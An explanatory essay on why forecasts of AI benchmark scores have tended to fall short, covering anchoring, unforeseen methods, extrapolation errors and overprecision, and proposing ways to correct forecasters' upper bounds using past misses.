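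Another remedy is to measure errors on the log-odds scale, which replaces a score p with ln(p/(1−p)), so that a percentage point near 0% or 100% counts for more than one near 50%. On that scale, the survey's seven-point overestimate on SWE-bench Verified is almost as large as its 13-point underestimate on OSWorld. The error on Cybench is still nearly twice as large as either.

### Which forecasts lean low

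Forecasts of benchmark scores probably do lean low. Ten of the 12 results were above the median forecast, and Prieto's comparison between subjects also supports this. Because scores have limits, this evidence may understate how low the forecasts lean. Forecasts don't lean low on every measure of AI, though. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. But they also badly underestimated revenue, so their forecasts of real-world measures weren't all too high.

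Whether forecasts lean low also depends on who made them. Hypermind's crowd and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament leaned low most clearly, while the AI experts in that tournament gave higher and more accurate forecasts. The AI Digest respondents, who mostly expected rapid progress, were about right on benchmarks, and *AI 2027* was too high. But within the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

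Whether a forecast is too low may depend as much on when it was made as on who made it. Cotra, one of the better forecasters on record, came third in the AI Digest survey. She mostly overestimated benchmark scores for 2025 but soon concluded in Planned Obsolescence that her time-horizon forecast for 2026 was too low. The large underestimates on MATH and FrontierMath were made just before scores jumped with the release of a new model, and forecasts made soon after the jump were closer or slightly too high.

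Many of the ranges were too narrow. The best evidence for this comes from Metaculus, where results often fell well outside the middle of the forecast, both above and below. But narrow ranges can't fully explain the misses on benchmarks, because nearly all the known results outside the range were above it. The Hypermind forecasters in 2021 needed a higher median as well as a longer upper tail, though someone forecasting FrontierMath just after o3 needed a slightly lower median.

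## Why would forecasters leave too little room for fast progress?

A forecast may be too low because the forecaster started from an old score, left out methods that didn't exist yet, extended a trend badly or assumed that whatever is hard for people is hard for a computer. Psychologists have also measured how poorly people estimate ranges and extrapolate growth. Unforeseen methods are the best explanation for the huge miss on MATH, but several smaller misses came from ignoring trends that were already visible. No single mistake explains the whole record, because some forecasts were too high.

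### Starting from the last published score

People who estimate by adjusting a starting number often adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. For a benchmark forecast, the obvious starting number is the current record, which the question usually includes. If the record given is out of date, the forecaster also starts too low.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), shows how much can depend on the starting number. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he predicts what share of US ride-hailing trips will be in vehicles that drive themselves. The question gave a share of 0.27% for late 2024. His medians were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which is what 0.27% becomes if it doubles every year:

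0.27 × 2³ ≈ 2.2

0.27 × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3

If the true starting share had been twice as high, the same method would have given forecasts twice as high. Mayland checks how the institute calculated its starting figure and whether it will calculate the result the same way. Someone filling in an online survey is less likely to check either.

The AI Digest survey gave respondents several outdated figures. For SWE-bench Verified, it first listed a record of 55%, although OpenAI's o3 reached 71.7% while the survey was open. Epoch AI read the respondents' written reasons and found that some of those who expected slower progress were still using the 55% figure. But the median forecast was still too high. For revenue, many respondents expected growth by a factor of two to three each year, which caused more error than the outdated starting figure.

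If forecasters generally kept their predictions too close to the current score, they would predict only part of the rise each time. They did this on some benchmarks but not on others.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as a share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
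| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

Anchoring may mostly affect people who put in little effort. On RE-Bench, those who forecast less than 0.9 gave Epoch AI very little reasoning, and some called their number a naive guess. Other respondents forecast more than 1.82, which is about the highest possible score. Anchoring is a more plausible explanation for Hypermind's forecasts than for the AI Digest group's, because Hypermind's forecasters earned very little and saw the current record beside each question.

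### Methods nobody has thought of yet

Forecasters usually imagine today's methods getting somewhat better. They may assign no probability to gains from methods that nobody has tried yet, even if new methods have often raised scores in the past.

Google's Minerva combined several changes. The model wrote out its working, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, this technique had recently given gains of about 40% on the simpler word problems of GSM8K and roughly 5% to 25% on other tasks. Google also trained Minerva on far more mathematical text, whereas earlier data collectors had often filtered out formulas. Majority voting then added almost 17 points. Without it, the MATH record would have been about 33%, still far above the 20% that Hypermind's forecasters thought extremely unlikely. Overlooking majority voting therefore can't explain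 their miss unless they also overlooked most of the other changes.

A jump in MATH scores may also have been more likely because many of the problems require the same basic skills. In comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Owain Evans noted that GPT-2 had scored below 15% on nearly every subject and difficulty level in MATH. He suggested that the model might have been so weak at basic arithmetic that it had no chance on most problems. Once a model can do arithmetic and elementary algebra reliably, it has a chance at many more problems at once.

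Suppose, for example, that every problem takes ten steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of the problems (0.8¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 60% (0.95¹⁰). A forecaster who sees only the final scores would think the second model was far better at mathematics, when it mainly made fewer calculation errors. Steinhardt's group estimated that such errors still accounted for about 30% of Minerva's mistakes.

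Forecasters also go wrong by considering new ideas one at a time. If researchers are trying eight independent ideas, each with a 10% chance of adding 20 points within the year, each idea will probably fail, but there is a 57% chance that at least one works. A forecaster who leaves out every idea that will probably fail therefore leaves out a gain of 20 points or more that is more likely than not. Steinhardt partly avoided this mistake in 2022 by listing possible improvements and adding up their expected gains.

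New methods explain Hypermind's first miss on MMLU less well. The crowd forecast 57.1% for June 2022, but DeepMind's large language model Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, and its successor Chinchilla reached 67.5% the following March. Both answered after seeing a few examples, as GPT-3 had. DeepMind used computing power in a new way for Chinchilla, making it a quarter of Gopher's size and training it on much more text, but Gopher had already passed the forecast without that change.

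Once people have seen a new method work, they may expect too much from it. Some AI Digest respondents expected reasoning models to do especially well on SWE-bench Verified, and the group's forecast was too high. The respondents who forecast FrontierMath just after o3 also overshot. In May 2025, the analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review expected the record to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, but it reached only 40.7%.

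### Straight lines through percentages

Scores on a new benchmark often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once few unsolved problems remain. Forecasters who extend a straight line from the early scores will therefore predict scores that are too low for the middle period, and those who extend one from the middle scores will predict too high for the end.

The log-odds scale removes much of this curve. A record that starts at 5% and rises by one unit of log-odds a year will be 13% after one year, 28% after two, 51% after three, 74% after four and 89% after five. Someone who sees only the first two scores and adds 7.5 points each year will predict 28% after three years instead of 51%. Someone who sees the rise between the second and third years and adds that many points each year will predict 98% after five years instead of 89%.

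The same scale gives another measure of Hypermind's first misses:

MATH: ln(0.503/0.497) − ln(0.127/0.873) = 0.01 − (−1.93) = 1.94

MMLU: ln(0.68/0.32) − ln(0.571/0.429) = 0.75 − 0.29 ≈ 0.47

(The second line uses the rounded MMLU result. The exact score of 67.5% gives 0.44.) The odds of solving a MATH problem were seven times what the forecasters expected, and the odds of answering an MMLU question correctly were 1.6 times what they expected. The MATH miss was about three and a half times the MMLU miss in percentage points and about four times in log-odds, so its size is not just a result of measuring in percentages.

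Expecting scores to rise in a straight line wasn't the cause either. The 2021 crowd's forecasts for MATH curve upwards in percentage points and are much closer to a straight line in log-odds.

| Date | Record or 2021 forecast | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (record) | 6.9% | | |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 5.8 | 0.67 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 8 | 0.60 |
| June 2024 | 31% | 10 | 0.52 |
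| June 2025 | 52% | 21 | 0.88 |

The forecasters' predictions had a sensible shape, whether or not any of them thought in these terms, but they underestimated the speed. They expected the record to rise by 0.67 units by June 2022, and it rose by 2.61. MATH had so few earlier results that they had hardly any trend from which to estimate the speed, and changing the scale would not have given them one.

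After Minerva, extrapolating on either scale would have led forecasters to expect too much. Steinhardt's straight line gave 85% for June 2023, and the same calculation in log-odds gives just under 90%, but the record was 69.6%.

Forecasters seem to have lost more accuracy by ignoring the past trend than they would have by extending it in a straight line. Steinhardt's group estimated that the MMLU record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, which would have taken it from 67.5% to 81.9% by June 2023. The actual result was 86.4%, so a straight line would have been 4.5 points too low, while Hypermind's median forecast was almost 14 points too low. A straight line seems likely to have helped on Cybench too, where some respondents didn't extend the trend at all.

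### The best of many attempts

A forecaster who has a single good system in mind can fall well short of the record, which is the best of many scores.

In an invented example, each developer has one system, whose score next year is an independent draw from a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Each system has a 10% chance of scoring above 62.8%, its 90th percentile. The expected highest score rises with the number of systems.

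| Number of systems | Expected record | Chance that the record passes 62.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 61.6% | 41% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 65% |
| 20 | 68.7% | 88% |
| 50 | 72.5% | 99% |

With ten systems, a forecast of a typical system's score is about 15 points below the expected record, and even an upper quantile that looks cautious is below it. Each additional system raises the expected record by less than the one before, and going from 10 systems to 20 raises it by only 3.3 points.

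Real developers copy one another, which weakens the effect. If half of the variance in the example came from methods that all developers share, the expected record with ten systems would be 60.9% instead of 65.4%. A record also includes only systems that someone has tested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the RE-Bench record for 2025, but Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

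There is little direct evidence that forecasters make this mistake. Many start from the current record, which is already the best of many attempts, so they have included most of the effect without thinking about it. Their forecasts would still be too low if the number of attempts grew quickly, as it may once a benchmark becomes popular. But MATH had attracted few attempts before Minerva, which raised the record by more than 40 points. That was a large change in what a single system could do, and taking the best of many attempts doesn't explain it.

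### What is hard for people, and what companies publish

Forecasters often judge a benchmark by how hard its tasks would be for a person, a bias Mayland says he tries to resist. He cites Moravec's paradox, which is that computers can be good at what people find very hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find trivial, such as moving objects around. FRI asked how likely AI was, by 2030, to solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Mayland said 40%, while the median expert and the median superforecaster each said about 20%. But part of that gap may come from a public statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that such a solution might be close. Mayland gave weight to the statement, and others may not have seen it.

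The written reasons for the Cybench forecasts show this kind of judgement. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and many cited the difficulty of the hacking tasks, but Epoch AI's analyst couldn't see how they had turned that difficulty into a score. The tasks come from professional-level contests, so they are hard for people, but the existing record score and its recent growth were better evidence of how hard they would be for the next model.

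The cautious respondents thought OSWorld's tasks needed skill with images, which language models tend to lack. Much of the test turned out to be possible without the graphical interface, though probably few people knew that when they answered. The more optimistic respondents saw the benchmark as an engineering problem that researchers would solve if they spent enough time on it, and their forecasts were closer to the result.

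Judging problems by how hard they are for people can also make a forecast too high. Epoch AI's analyst had thought a score of 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was not unreasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. But models didn't solve the problems in order of their difficulty for people. They could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the mathematics the problem was meant to test.

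Surveys of AI researchers show errors in both directions. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked them when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence reports that progress was slower than they predicted in robotics and game-playing, but faster in language, including programming. Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, fits the robotics result but not the games result, since many games are hard for people. The forecasts in a second survey, in mid-2022, were worse. Researchers thought AI was years from writing a high-school history essay or answering factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did such things within months.

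The Cybench respondents' other reason for low forecasts was that companies would avoid publishing high scores, which would draw scrutiny to them by suggesting that their models could carry out cyberattacks. This was reasonable to consider, because an unpublished score can't set a record, but the respondents gave it too much weight.

Epoch AI thinks companies' reluctance to report dangerous abilities explains only a small part of the low forecast for OpenAI's weapons rating. A general belief that companies would hide such abilities should have lowered the forecasts for all of OpenAI's risk ratings, but the median respondent thought the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings would probably rise.

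### Experiments on ranges

Overprecision also occurs outside AI forecasting. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked people for low and high estimates of numbers such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The correct answers fell inside these ranges much less often than the participants expected.

How people are asked for an interval strongly affects how often it contains the answer. In an experiment with 80% intervals, the intervals contained the answer 39% of the time when people gave the whole interval at once, and 57% of the time when they estimated its two ends separately. Tournaments that ask for each quantile separately therefore use the better method, but 57% is still far below 80%.

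Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), measured overprecision separately from two other errors, misjudging one's own score and misjudging how it compares with other people's. They gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, the students assigned a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for another participant. Part of their possible pay depended on a proper scoring rule. From each answer, Moore and Healy took the range of scores whose total probability was closest to 90%. The students were 90.5% sure of these ranges on average, but the ranges contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. They contained it 55.1% of the time when students answered before seeing the quiz, and 85.6% when they answered just after taking it. Forecasting scores on a new benchmark with few results is more like predicting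 a quiz score before seeing the quiz.

On average, the students underestimated their scores on easy quizzes, guessing 8.64 when they had scored 8.86, and overestimated them on hard ones, guessing 1.50 when they had scored 0.71. Moore and Healy point out that a sensible person could make these errors. Someone with imperfect evidence should choose an estimate between what she expected beforehand and what the evidence suggests, so her estimate will be too low when the truth is unusually high.

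Suppose an AI forecaster knows that record benchmark scores usually rise by 10 points a year, and sees uncertain signs of a 30-point rise. If she trusts both equally, she will forecast 20. Forecasts made this way will be too low in years of very fast progress and too high in slow years, but unbiased over the long run. Several low forecasts from a fast period are therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than they seem. If fast years keep coming, however, she should raise her estimate of the usual yearly rise.

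Expertise doesn't reliably reduce overprecision. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information-technology professionals and university students for ranges on questions about both the industry and the university. When people answered about their own field, their ranges were centered closer to the right answer but were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts' ranges contained the answer no more often than novices' did. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' forecast for MATH likewise had a higher median than the superforecasters' but a smaller gap between the median and the 95th percentile.

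In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. He concluded that the readers were probably overconfident, although it was too early to score their answers. Overconfidence can in principle be detected before the results are known, because ranges that don't overlap can't all contain the result. But overly narrow ranges alone don't explain why benchmark forecasts would tend to be too low.

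### Experiments on growth

Exponential growth could lead forecasters to guess too low. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the early values of an index that grew about 2.7-fold each year and asked them for its value in the tenth year. Ninety percent guessed less than half the extrapolated value. An index growing that fast doubles in about eight months, so a guess of half the extrapolated value is only about eight months behind the trend.

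Their model of how people continue a series shows a larger error. As *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) summarises it, when the true growth factor is e^b, people behave as if it were α·e^(βb), with α close to 1 and β usually below 0.2. If a quantity doubles every year, someone with a β of 0.2 expects it to grow only about 15% a year. In the 1978 study, showing people more of the series didn't improve their forecasts.

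Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends accurately and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones. So the error seems to come from difficulty extending the curve, not from a general reluctance to predict high numbers.

AI forecasters did much better than Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants. The AI Digest respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the figure they were given, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected figure. With a β of 0.2, they would have expected it to grow less than 1.4-fold. Forecasters can look up growth rates and use a calculator, which removes most of the difficulty that the experiments measure.

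This explanation has other weaknesses. Benchmark percentages can't grow exponentially for long because they are capped at 100%, so the bias is more relevant to revenue, computing power and time horizons. Yet Prieto found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* (2023) that Metaculus forecasters overestimated computing power. He also found no strong evidence that their forecasts for about two years ahead were less accurate than those for within one year, although an error in the growth rate should compound over time.

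Expecting less than exponential growth can also be correct. The experiments score people's answers against exponential growth that never slows, but Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most real exponential growth eventually reaches a limit. A forecaster who expects a slowdown may be wrong only about when it will happen.

### Forecasts of energy costs

In the 1977 experiments of *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, participants misperceived decreasing exponential series much less than increasing ones, and about a quarter matched the statistical norm when the series was given in numbers. Experts nonetheless have a poor record of forecasting energy technologies whose costs keep falling.

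Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of energy-technology costs with forecasts from experience curves, which assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If cost falls by 20% per doubling, three doublings cut it to 51% of its starting level (0.8³). According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, the curves did better than the experts. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections have been too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. The record on AI benchmarks is similar, but forecasters don't always underestimate progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much from green hydrogen and carbon capture.

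Experts may go wrong when they turn what they know into a number. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation needed customising. They then used the history of similar technologies to convert those ratings into cost ranges. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. AI forecasters could similarly ask researchers how many teams are working on a benchmark and which promising ideas nobody has tried, then use the history of similar benchmarks to set the range. This method would have suited MATH in 2021, when it had almost no history of its own but scores on older benchmarks such as LAMBADA had already made large jumps.

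## How can past misses be used to correct an upper bound?

If results keep landing above a group's 90th percentiles, a planner can use the size of those misses to raise the group's next 90th percentile. The calculation is short, and it works whether the earlier forecasts were too low or only too narrow. But it requires at least nine comparable past forecasts, and few AI forecasters have that many. For now, the corrected bound depends heavily on which misses the planner counts.

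### A multiplier from past misses

The method compares each past miss with the distance from the forecaster's median to her 90th percentile. It measures both in log-odds, L(p) = ln(p/(1−p)).

1. For each past forecast, convert the median *m*, the 90th percentile *u* and the result *y* to log-odds.
2. Divide the miss by the forecaster's own spread: r = (L(*y*) − L(*m*)) / (L(*u*) − L(*m*)).
3. Sort the *n* ratios from smallest to largest. The multiplier *k* is the ratio in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
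4. For a new forecast, calculate L(bound) = L(*m*) + *k* × (L(*u*) − L(*m*)) and convert it back to a percentage.

A result at the median has a ratio of 0, and one at the 90th percentile has a ratio of 1. If a forecaster gives a median of 40% and a 90th percentile of 60%, and the score turns out to be 70%, her ratio is 1.25/0.81, or about 1.54.

Suppose her record gives *k* = 2, and she makes another forecast with the same median and 90th percentile:

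L(bound) = −0.405 + 2 × 0.811 = 1.216

bound = 1/(1 + e^−1.216) ≈ 77%

The planner would then use 77% instead of 60% as the score that has a one in ten chance of being too low.

In percentage points, the same multiplier would give a similar figure, 80%. But for a forecast with a median of 70% and a 90th percentile of 90%, it would give an impossible 110%, while log-odds give 97%. There is also some evidence that log-odds suit benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a single capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In its model, the log-odds of a score equal α(C − D), where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. On a given benchmark, the same gain in capability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting score. The fit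 is far from perfect, partly because some AI models are unusually good at one kind of task.

A planner can use the multiplier *k* without deciding whether past forecasts suffered from directional bias or overprecision, because both push results past the 90th percentile and so raise *k*. The multiplier doesn't change the median, so anyone who needs a central forecast has to correct that separately.

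*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) tested a two-sided version of this method on 12 ordinary data sets, such as house prices and bike rentals. It compared the method with a simpler correction from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), which adds a fixed amount to every range instead of multiplying its width. Both produced ranges that contained about 90% of the results, as intended, but the multiplier's ranges were wider on every data set, by 0.5% to 12%.

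They also found that the multiplier sometimes gives extremely wide ranges, because it divides by the distance between the median and the 90th percentile, which can be close to zero. If a forecaster's median is 40%, her 90th percentile is 41% and the result is 45%, the ratio is 4.9, although her median was only five points too low. Before using a very large ratio, a planner should therefore check whether it came from a big miss or a very narrow range.

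### How long a record is needed

A 90% bound needs at least nine past cases. Suppose the nine past ratios and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The new ratio then has a one in ten chance of being the largest. If the planner sets *k* to the largest past ratio, the new result has at most a one in ten chance of exceeding the corrected bound. With *n* past cases, the chance is at most 1/(*n* + 1), so a 95% bound needs 19 cases and a 99% bound needs 99.

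Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction. It is distribution-free, meaning it assumes nothing about how the forecaster's errors are distributed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general rule for which ratio to pick. For a 90% bound with eight cases, the rule picks the ninth smallest ratio, but there are only eight. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the rule as adding one more case at infinity, which would be the ninth here. Infinite log-odds correspond to a score of 100%, so a planner with only eight cases can't guarantee a 90% bound below a perfect score.

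The guarantee is also an average over many possible records, and the nine past ratios in any one record may all be small by luck. About 13% of nine-case records would produce a bound that new results exceed more than one time in five (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). With 99 cases and the same 90% target, the chance of such a bound is well under 1%.

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. To get even ten ratios for benchmark scores, a planner would have to combine forecasts from very different groups:

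| Forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, MATH, 2022 | 4.6 or more |
| Hypermind crowd, MMLU, 2022 | 1.3 or more |
| 2022 tournament superforecasters, MMLU | 1.1 |
| 2022 tournament superforecasters, MATH | 1.0 |
| 2022 tournament superforecasters, QuALITY | 0.7 |
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath, 2025 | 0.5 |
| Steinhardt, MMLU, 2023 | 0.3 |
| Steinhardt, MATH, 2023 | −0.2 |
| Hypermind crowd, Something Something v2, 2022 | Between 0 and 1.3 |
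| Hypermind crowd, adversarial CIFAR-10, 2022 | Between −1.3 and 0 |

(Most of these forecasters didn't publish a 90th percentile, so the ratios assume a bell curve in log-odds through the figures they did publish. The first ratio also assumes that Hypermind's 95th percentile for MATH was no higher than 20%.)

With ten cases, the rule uses the largest ratio, which is 4.6 or more. That would raise a 90th percentile of 60% to at least 97%, a bound so high that it rules out almost no scores. Without Hypermind's MATH forecast, nine cases remain, and the largest ratio comes from Hypermind's MMLU forecast. That ratio would raise the 60% to at least 65%, but calculating how much higher would require the crowd's full distribution.

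The correction therefore depends almost entirely on one miss, and would until the record had 19 cases, when the rule would use the second-largest ratio. Adding a fixed amount of log-odds instead of multiplying makes the MATH miss less dominant and would raise the 60% to about 87%, but the result would still depend on that one case.

### When past cases aren't comparable

The ten forecasts in the table are not exchangeable, because some forecasters earned a few dollars while others worked for months, and because MATH and MMLU each appear three times. A planner who wants a bound for one group's forecasts should use that group's own record, but each of these groups has fewer than nine published results on benchmark scores.

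Results within a single group may still share a cause. If one shock gives all nine benchmarks in a year the same ratio, they count as only one case. The next year's shock is as likely to produce a higher ratio as a lower one, so a bound that should fail one time in ten fails half the time. Three such years would lower the failure rate to one in four. For a true 90% bound, the planner needs results from nine separate occasions, regardless of how many benchmarks each includes.

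That would take nine years at one occasion a year, and the pace of AI progress may change in the meantime. Ho and colleagues looked for such a change in their data and found that the best models improved by 0.352 units of capability a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

A change like this can make an old multiplier too small. A forecaster who learned in the slower period might expect scores to rise by one unit of log-odds a year, with a 90th percentile of 1.5 units. If her ratios were usually between −1 and 1, her multiplier would be about 1. If scores then started to rise 1.95 times as fast and she kept forecasting one unit, a typical result would have a ratio of 1.9, and scores would exceed the corrected bound in most years. Dropping the older cases would help, but it would leave her too few to support a 90% bound.

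New versions of a test cause less trouble as long as the forecast and the result use the same version, because stretching the log-odds scale multiplies the miss and the spread by the same factor. If a forecast about the old version resolves on the new one, the planner has to know how to convert scores from one version to the other. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. The comparisons he studied had six and seven such systems.

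### Other ways to raise the bound

A planner with a short record of past forecasts can average the participants' whole distributions instead of taking the median of their 90th percentiles. In an invented example, three forecasters give bell curves with medians of 20%, 40% and 60%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The median of their 90th percentiles is 53%. The average of their distributions gives a 29% chance of a score above 53%, and its 90th percentile is 65%.

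Pooling whole distributions, which widened the LEAP experts' range for AI-assisted work, is easy and needs no past results. But the pooled range will be too wide if the individual forecasts are already well calibrated. Pooling also can't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as nearly all of Hypermind's forecasters did on MATH. Recruiting more people doesn't fix that either. In Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy, Metaculus forecasts with more participants were no more accurate, although every question already had at least 25.

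Giving more weight to forecasters with good records should help in principle, and a little evidence suggests that it does. Before the tournament that Prieto mainly studied, Metaculus ran another set of AI questions for a mix of its top forecasters and AI-safety experts. This group averaged 1.77 on a logarithmic score, compared with 0.70 for the tournament's crowd. Higher scores are better, and zero is no better than treating every value as equally likely. But the groups answered different questions, and the first group's score comes from only 11 questions.

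It also takes a long time to find out who is well calibrated. Over ten independent questions, a calibrated forecaster has a 74% chance of seeing at most one result above her 90th percentile. A forecaster who sees such results 20% of the time, twice as often as she should, still has a 38% chance. The calibrated forecaster is therefore only about twice as likely to produce a record that good. Forecasters have longer records on other subjects, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had excellent ones and still underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark.

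Practice at stating ranges, with quick feedback, is meant to reduce overprecision. In Soll and Klayman's experiments, participants' 80% ranges contained 57% of the answers at best. If those ranges were centered correctly and the errors followed a bell curve, they would have needed to be 1.6 times as wide to contain 80%. A multiplier of 1.6 raises the 60% in our example to 71%. That would be a useful correction for ordinary overprecision, but MATH needed a multiplier of 4.6. Practice with trivia also gives people no reason to raise a median that is too low. Feedback on benchmark forecasts would be more relevant, but forecasters usually have to wait a year for it.

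The large misses had more to do with methods nobody had thought of, so it makes sense to allow for those directly. A forecaster first makes her usual forecast, assuming that today's methods gradually improve. She then adds a probability that a new method will raise scores much more. Minerva's MATH score was 1.94 units of log-odds above Hypermind's forecast. If the forecaster with a median of 40% and a 90th percentile of 60% allows for another surprise of that size, her 90th percentile changes as follows:

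| Chance of a surprise as large as Minerva's | New 90th percentile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 15% | 79% |

Even with a 15% chance of a breakthrough, her median rises only to 43%. This is the most sensible of these remedies for a new benchmark, because it lengthens the upper tail without treating a breakthrough as likely. However, the forecaster has to judge the probability, and small changes in it move the bound a lot. Past jumps on benchmarks such as LAMBADA and SuperGLUE can help her estimate it, but only if she also counts the benchmarks where scores didn't jump.

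### Extending trends

Mechanical trend rules aren't subject to human caution, and individual forecasters failed to beat them in the 2022 tournament. They also help when past cases are scarce, because a planner can apply the same rule to old data at many starting dates, compare each forecast with what happened next and use the errors to set a range. But the forecast periods overlap, so 20 starting dates don't give 20 independent cases. Choosing the rule after seeing the data will also make it look more accurate than it was.

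Trend rules can also give forecasts that are too low. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capability of the best models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The line slightly underestimated later capability, probably because reasoning models such as o1 arrived. Every model that raised the record after that date was a reasoning model. The researchers chose the date because it was the worst case for their forecasting method, so the backtest shows that a trend forecast can be too low when AI methods change, but not how often this happens.

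They also tested whether their method could detect an acceleration soon after it began. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. A planner who raised the bound every time the method signaled an acceleration would often be reacting to noise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has had a similar problem with its 80% time horizon for hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, then lowered the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9. Two new models, Anthropic's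 Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

To check how much its February estimate depended on individual models, AISI recalculated it with each one left out and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range covers only uncertainty about the past trend, not the chance that the pace will change, so it is not a forecast range. AISI also warns that its curve is not a prediction. It can't say exactly how far the new models exceeded the trend, because its test has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos completed all of them every time.

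Lyptus Research found a similar speed-up, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. The longer trend may be out of date, while the shorter one is based on few models. Calculating both and treating the faster one as a plausible outcome, not as an upper limit, would at least have reduced the error here.

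### Correcting for a bias that is already gone

All these corrections assume that forecasters will keep making the same errors, but forecasters also read about their misses and may adjust. In the AI Digest survey, the ranges for benchmark scores were already about wide enough, and the FrontierMath forecasts made just after o3's result were too high.

Suppose a planner wants a bound that results will exceed one time in ten, and a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve in log-odds. If the forecaster is well calibrated and the planner doubles the distance from her median to her 90th percentile, results will exceed the new bound only about one time in 190. The planner would then prepare for scores that almost never occur. If her spread should have been twice as wide and the planner doesn't widen it, results will exceed her 90th percentile 26% of the time.

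The worst overcorrection happens when the forecaster and the planner both adjust for the same past miss. Suppose the forecaster has read about the miss on MATH and raised her 90th percentile from 60% to 77%. A planner who doesn't know this and applies *k* = 2 gets a bound of 94%. To avoid this, forecasters should give their honest ranges, and organisers should score those ranges before anyone corrects them. The planner should calculate *k* from the same group's recent forecasts and let it fall below 1 if their ranges have become too wide.

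Forecasters who know about past underestimates may still correct for them too little. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI had revised its forecasts upwards throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it forecast.

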